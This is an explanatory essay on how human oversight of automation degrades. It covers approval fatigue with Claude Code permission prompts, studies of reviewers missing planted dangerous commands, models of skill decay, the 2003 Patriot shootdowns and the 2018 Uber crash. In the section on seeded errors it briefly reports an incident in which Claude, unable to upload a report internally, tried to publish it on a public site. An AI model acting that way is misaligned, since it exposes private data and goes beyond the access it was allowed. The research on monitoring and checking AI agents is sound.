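Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving after many prompts. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

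Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. In a small survey in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read them carefully.

Attentive reviewers can have a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have replaced step-by-step approval with another kind of monitoring. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

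Reviewers of finished code also seem to become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half, when they also wrote fewer comments. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months.

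Yu and colleagues think that reviewers probably became used to the agents and checked less. But reviewers would also have approved more code and commented less if the agents' code had improved. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is somewhat at odds with better code being the cause, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

### Dangerous commands and silent defects

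An experimenter can distinguish fatigue from justified trust by planting errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the study was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

The testers rejected the commands only 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

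Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline could be a vigilance decrement, or it could arise because people who click through prompts quickly see more of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, or how many safe commands the testers rejected.

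The results also suggest that the testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Together they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested reviewers with subtler errors. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

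Programming skill seemed to help, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

In another two tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that any extra caution wears off quickly, which would make training that exposes people to failures less useful. But the 1 in 11 figure is based on only six people. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of the silent defects, so it isn't clear that the failures helped much even at first.

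Feedback may have helped more. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 51% in the next three. Practice could also explain the improvement.

### What the prompt shows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does.

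*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of prompt. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Many were unsafe only because of an earlier step. For example, an agent might copy private data into a file and then ask to send that file to an approved recipient.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
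|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Fuller prompts made people reject more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones, but they also seem to have helped people tell the two apart. If a rejected unsafe request counts as a hit and a rejected safe one as a false alarm, d′ rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last version. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the gain from rearranging it could be due to chance.

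Real reviewers would probably miss more unsafe requests, because far fewer than half of the requests they see are unsafe. They would also have to spend about 28 more minutes a day if they reviewed 100 prompts and each took an extra 17 seconds.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

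### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Rest and better prompts won't help a reviewer who no longer knows the work well enough to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that handing work to AI agents tends to put reviewers in this position, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge's plant operators, people who hand over the work get out of practice, in this case at weighing evidence and noticing what looks wrong.

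Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't measure it. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could make agents produce more of it, which would make reviewing them even harder.

They cite several kinds of evidence for the loss of skill. People who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. After doctors had begun using AI, they found fewer growths when they worked without it.

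Much of this evidence concerns people using AI rather than overseeing it. The essay writers weren't supervising an agent. The developers took shortcuts, but they may not have checked more carefully before. The evidence makes it plausible that relying on AI weakens some skills, but it is less clear that overseeing AI does.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment offer a little support, since those with more experience of agents were no better at finding defects.
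- **Better tools will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but argue that explanations can create misplaced trust and that no interface can prevent fatigue in long sessions.
- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training based on human approval depends on the reviewers whose judgement is in doubt.

An automated check doesn't have to be perfect to do better than reviewers who catch 14% of dangerous commands. But if it does most of the checking, people may not be able to take over when it fails.

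### Colonoscopies without AI

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations performed without AI before and after several medical centres introduced AI-assisted detection. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

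The study was observational, so it can't show that the doctors lost skill. If patients examined without AI in the later period had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as good as ever. The doctors may also have kept their skill but made less effort when the AI was absent, in which case retraining would do little good.

Gan and Gan suggest a study that could separate these explanations. An organisation would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, and regularly test everyone on cases with known answers while they work without the tool. Some teams could also receive extra training, to see whether it prevents any decline.

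### When a better checker leaves people less prepared

Gan and Gan's model shows how a sensible organisation could let its reviewers' skill fade. The organisation checks work for errors with both people and an automated checker, and their evidence adds up:

d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

Basic evidence is what an untrained person could detect. When the checker fails, its term drops to zero. Human skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training, and it spends the amount that minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and undetected errors.

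The table compares two organisations after their checkers have worked without interruption for a long time. All the figures are model outputs, not measurements, and the false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Human skill | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
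| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

Human skill adds little to detection when the checker is the stronger one. According to the formula, moving from the lower skill level to the higher one raises detection from 53% to 87% with the weaker checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the stronger checker. The organisation therefore stops paying for practice, and its reviewers are poorly prepared when the checker fails.

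This may still be the better choice on average. In a simulation where the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, the organisation with the stronger checker misses 8.8% of errors overall, compared with 15.0% for the other. But while the checker is unavailable, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An organisation that can't accept this could require that it always be able to detect at least half of all errors, which would add about 15% to its costs.

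Retraining after the checker fails may come too late. If new training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill each period, the organisation must start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs (1/0.9³). Accepting more false alarms would help immediately. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the organisation with the stronger checker would detect 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 21.5%.

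The model assumes that people and the checker contribute independent evidence. Anthropic's testers seem to have missed many of the same commands as auto mode, so that assumption may not hold for AI agents. The conclusion could also fail if a better checker made human expertise more useful, for example by pointing experts to the cases that need their judgement.

Something similar could happen with auto mode. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code may go back to asking the user, who by then may have had little practice reviewing commands. But prompts would be rarer and more likely to matter, which might make the user more careful. Claude Code users already reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety.

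### Keeping reviewers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, most of which they have not tested on people supervising agents. Employers could ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. They could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and drop output targets that discourage checking.

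Some industries already require regular practice. As Gan and Gan describe, a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Practice is harder to verify when it is only encouraged. The US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the regulator was poorly placed to tell how often pilots did so.

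Conklin and colleagues propose forced-review sampling for a submarine's cyber-defence display. Their system would handle more alerts automatically when the operator was busy, but would still periodically make the operator review some cases. They hope this would keep the operator's trust in line with the system's performance, but have not tested it.

Forced review gives people practice at checking but few errors to find. If the system mishandles one alert in 1,000 and an operator reviews 20 random alerts a day, the operator will see a mistake about once every 50 working days.

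### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

An employer can address this by planting errors among the actions submitted to reviewers for approval, much as airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting artificial failures, outputs already known to be bad, or replays of near misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should take a break, change tasks or retrain. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

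A fair test has to count false alarms as well as misses, and it needs a lot of errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 45 out of 50. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of plausible true rates, is

(p + c²/2n ± c√(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n)

Here p is the share of planted errors the reviewer caught, n is the number planted, and c is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the formula gives 0.871 ± 0.085, so the reviewer's true rate is probably between about 79% and 96%. An employer who requires 90% can't tell whether this reviewer meets the standard. If the reviewer caught 450 out of 500, the range would narrow to about 87% to 92%. But if one action in 100 contains a planted error and the reviewer handles 200 actions a day, it would take 250 working days to test the reviewer on 500 errors.

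The interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 55% of ratings that were wrong by four points, but only 29% of those wrong by two. A test that used only four-point errors would badly overestimate how well the experts catch smaller ones.

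Planted errors should therefore be of the same kinds as real ones and about as hard to spot. They should also fit the work in progress, because reviewers could learn to recognise commands that have nothing to do with the task. An incident at Anthropic would be a good example to copy. When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer focused only on delivering the report could easily have approved that.

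Even realistic planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. These experiments also used planted errors only to measure detection, so it is unclear whether planting them regularly would keep reviewers alert.

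## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot, a highly automated missile-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Each time, Patriot had reported an incoming enemy missile, and soldiers could have overruled it.

### How Patriot engaged a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar tracks an object, and a computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers a coded identification signal. Crew members see the classification as a symbol on a display. They are supposed to judge whether it makes sense, given what they know about other aircraft in the area, and whether the rules of engagement allow them to fire.

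According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but in automatic mode they have few other ways to influence an engagement.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He says the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley believes using the mode in the war made the Army complacent. The Army later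 reduced training and used less experienced crews.

In 2003, Patriot was again used mainly to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none caused damage. Slowing the system to protect friendly aircraft could therefore have led to deaths on the ground.

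### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was returning to an air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March (still 22 March in London, the date in official reports) and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for their battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired after their identification signal received no reply.

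The RAF board found eight contributory factors. One was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was broad enough to cover many weapons from around the world. The descending Tornado matched this definition. The board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado also had a faulty transponder, the device that answers identification signals. The ground crew had tested it successfully before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. A power failure was the likely cause, and the cockpit instruments might not have shown it. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 signal, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as another factor, though they would have made no difference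 if the power failure had disabled both modes.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, they might have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on the evidence they had, and the board judged that these rules gave friendly aircraft too little protection. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. The last two factors were the Tornado's route home, which took no account of where the Patriot batteries were, and misleading instructions for flying without a working transponder.

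The eight factors did not include inattention by the crew. The crew noticed the symbol, checked for a reply and did what they had been trained to do, so greater alertness might have made them fire sooner. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

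On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier after a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last email home.

Two accounts describe what happened next. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. The reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

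In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar had caused the computer to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile, but it found White's F/A-18.

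The accounts differ on whether the operators were tracking the jet itself and whether anybody meant to fire. Hawley offers an explanation for the false track, whereas Central Command gave no reason for the mistake in its public summary. But he was writing 14 years later, in what he calls a mostly personal story.

On either account, the second look failed. Putting launchers on standby gave the crews time but no new information about the target. If Central Command was right, having several stations look at the track made matters worse. The benefit of a second observer at Fort Bliss is a poor guide here, because the Patriot stations used the same kind of equipment and told each other their conclusions, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

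### What closer attention could have changed

Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, saw the shootdowns partly as a problem of vigilance. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (*Armed Forces Journal*, 2011) reports that Vane also complained of "unwarranted trust in automation".

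The second complaint fits the evidence better. Both shootdowns were false alarms rather than missed signals, which looks more like automation bias than a vigilance decrement. A rest break or a second observer would not have fixed the Tornado's transponder, the lack of communications equipment, the computer's overly broad definition of a missile or the rules of engagement.

Closer attention might have helped if the operators had used it to look for signs that the computer was wrong. But they would have needed training and experience to know what those signs were, and better information than the isolated battery in Kuwait could easily get.

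The F/A-18 crew had a slightly better chance of survival. A tactical director who kept track of the batteries' mode might have realised what the order would do, though a system that can fire on an order to get "ready" makes that mistake easy. An Army board also decided that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the engagement, but Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, which identifies friendly aircraft by their replies to a coded signal, performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply, a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and it should have been doubted more than it was.

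Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But US batteries made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft.

| What Patriot reported | Engagements by US batteries | Real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 |
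| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 |

These figures leave out any mistakes that crews caught before firing, and a single anti-radiation case is weak evidence. Still, crews probably had more reason to trust a ballistic missile warning than an anti-radiation one. Teaching them to trust the system in general would not have prepared them to treat the two warnings differently.

### Training crews to doubt the computer

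Hawley argues that Patriot training was too short for such a complex system and aimed mainly at qualifying crews for duty. Crews practised fixed drills, and passing them became the measure of readiness. The Army's own board criticised this emphasis on drills over critical thinking and said Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

According to Hawley, Army personnel practices also rarely kept operators in place for the several years of full-time work needed to reach even a basic professional level. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew can't tell when to intervene.

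He recommends that crews learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they need to check it. Instructors should give them difficult cases beyond the standard drills. He warns that simulators alone may not be enough, because the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene are also the hardest to train for. He also wants developers to test designs with expert operators early enough to change the designs.

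The laboratory worked with the Army's air-defence school to build a demonstration course for soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Expert operators taught the course, which used deliberate practice, a method for building expertise. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much better these soldiers became at catching the computer's mistakes.

The experiment by Bahner and colleagues offers some support for exercises in which the system makes mistakes, but practice with missed faults did not make students better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Patriot exercises should therefore include friendly aircraft that the computer labels as missiles and tracks of objects that do not exist, as well as missiles that the computer fails to report.

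Such exercises could also make crews slower to respond, as false alarms did with Wickens and colleagues' student pilots. A Patriot crew that hesitates could let a real missile through, so exercises need to include plenty of simulated missile attacks and score crews on both missed missiles and mistaken shots.

### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the first change was that the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

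The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a target. It gives crews the control they had tried to get by keeping launchers on standby, without the risk that readying a launcher will fire a missile. A crew that trusts the computer too much could still approve a bad engagement.

Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added oversight of decisions to fire. Its training began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question the computer's classification, but did not become much longer. In operational tests of new software, the same sorts of mistakes still occurred, especially when events did not follow the script.

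The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reached similar conclusions. In 2010, it found that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. Its 2014 assessment, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, found that training remained inadequate for complex engagements. There was no money to fix the problem, and managers decided to accept the risk to the next operational test. In 2017, DOT&E said that training was still inadequate, as it had been in three earlier tests. In 2018, it reported that the training problems continued and that there were new problems in how people and the system worked together.

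The 2017 assessment also listed recommendations that the Army had yet to carry out. One was to test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, which would better resemble the crowded skies of 2003. Another was to fire at an anti-radiation missile target to check the Army's computer models of that threat. A third was to launch test targets without announcing the time. A crew that knows when a target is coming doesn't need to stay vigilant, so success in an announced test is weak evidence of how it would perform after hours of waiting.

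The RAF's commander recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and making the cockpit warning cover every type of transponder failure. These measures would address a cause of the Tornado's loss without requiring Patriot crews to be more careful.

Poor preparation also contributed to a more recent shootdown, in which the US Navy hit one of its own jets. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found rushed training and failed equipment were among the causes.

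### Who took the blame

The published findings on the Tornado largely cleared the Patriot crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it faulted the rules, the training and the computer's criteria. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

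The findings on the F/A-18 are harder to reconcile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command's summary gave no details. Hawley says an Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement. In December 2004, however, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Perhaps the Army rejected the board's recommendation. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

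Hawley thought the reprimand was unjustified because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His team at the Army Research Laboratory traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that software engineers, trainers, testers and commanders had made years earlier. Hawley has a stake in this conclusion, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the software, displays and operating procedures, and the Army's own board faulted Patriot's developers and users for their "blind faith in technology".

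None of these published findings personally faults a designer or senior commander. The only person any of them singles out for punishment is the tactical director, who had seconds to undo a mistake that the system's design had made easy.

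## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had been watching their displays when they fired, Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, a federal agency, investigates the causes of transport accidents but does not assign legal blame.

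### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras, a laser scanner and its own driving software. It was doing 44 mph on a lit road when the radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 350 feet ahead, crossing from the left. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
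|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

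Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it couldn't detect that Herzberg was moving across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators met them routinely.

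The software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but 1.2 seconds before impact there was no longer room. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and so that the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision, not if it would just reduce the severity. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

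Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The one-second wait probably mattered less than Uber's limits on braking. The car was roughly 73 feet from Herzberg when the wait began, and full braking could have stopped it in about 68 feet. But Uber allowed the software to increase the braking only gradually, so by a rough estimate, braking immediately would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

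### Where Vasquez was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's face. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

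The driver last looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Police said she looked up 0.5 seconds before impact, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash* (Sperling, 2018).

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. That estimate may be slightly low, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop. A car braking to a stop covers about half the distance it would at a steady speed in the same time, so the operator probably had at least half a second more.

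A vigilance decrement doesn't explain the crash well. Vasquez put the phone in the console before she left the garage, and the streaming began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before she reached a public road. Her attention didn't fade after a long watch, so an extra rest break probably wouldn't have helped.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That is plausible, since she had driven the route 73 times and the car had prompted her to take over only once that night, for about ten seconds. But one trip can't show what she believed about the car. She may have trusted it too much, or she may have been bored and known that nobody was likely to check.

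### One operator on a loop

When Vasquez began training in 2017, each car carried two people. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the person in the driver's seat ideally called out obstacles and signs, and a colleague with a laptop checked whether the software had detected them. This gave the driver a reason to keep searching the road, even when the car needed no help.

In autumn 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person after installing a tablet that made it easier to record events. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars. Some employees heard that it was meant to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor.

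The work was repetitive. Vasquez's route was an 11.2-mile loop, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Employees recalled that company leaders wanted them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber boasted of driving 84,000 miles a week. Uber required a break only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving, whereas EU airport screeners must stop inspecting X-ray images after 20 minutes.

Operators also told Wired that it had been easier to stay focused when the cars made frequent, dramatic mistakes, which is roughly what Bainbridge would have expected. Working alone made the problem worse. Two operators whom Uber fired for using their phones said they would never have done so with a colleague in the car.

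One of them, Adam Caplinger, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. The video showed that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he didn't remember doing. His case suggests that operators can't reliably report their own lapses, and firing someone who admits a lapse gives others a reason to keep quiet.

On 13 March, five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division emailed executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained operators and frequent damage to the cars. He urged them to put a second operator back in each car.

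### Cameras that nobody checked

Supervisors could have watched video from the camera facing each operator, but they seldom did. Uber told the NTSB that managers spot-checked the videos at random, but it couldn't document how often and said the checks usually followed a report of a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, firing nine and retraining nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

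One supervisor told Wired that the company didn't want operators to feel spied on. That is a reasonable concern, but regular checks need not have been very intrusive or time-consuming. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching ten minutes of video from each operator once a week would have taken each supervisor about two hours and 40 minutes. A supervisor would almost certainly have noticed an operator looking down as often as Vasquez did that night, although nobody knows whether that night was typical of her.

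At Fort Bliss, trainees detected far more signals when an officer looked in on them about every half-hour. Uber's operators always had a camera pointed at them, but they had little reason to think anybody was watching.

Uber gave Vasquez a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria directly measured how well she watched the road.

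### The Volvo's own brakes

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash and found that its systems would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. Even when the simulated driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

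Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard Volvo on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar and worked with Volvo on the conflicting commands so that both systems could run together. An employer that relies on an operator to catch rare failures should be especially reluctant to switch off a working safeguard.

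### Probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan, or dedicated safety manager.

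The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. Blood tests had found a high level of methamphetamine.

Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis, which found that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The two findings are compatible, since an attentive operator could have prevented the crash even if few people would stay attentive. But the criticism has some merit, because Uber relied on its operators to monitor automation and then removed the colleague who might have helped them.

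Still, streaming a show for the whole trip goes well beyond the lapses expected of a conscientious observer. Vasquez might have missed Herzberg even with the phone put away, but she would have been much more likely to see her.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also accused Uber's managers of automation complacency. He thought they removed the second operator partly because the tests had been going so well. Seeing few failures may lead managers to cut back on supervision, much as it can lead operators to stop watching the road.

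### Monitoring the driver

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and required the one in the driver's seat to take a break after two hours. It also installed a camera system that monitored the driver's attention.

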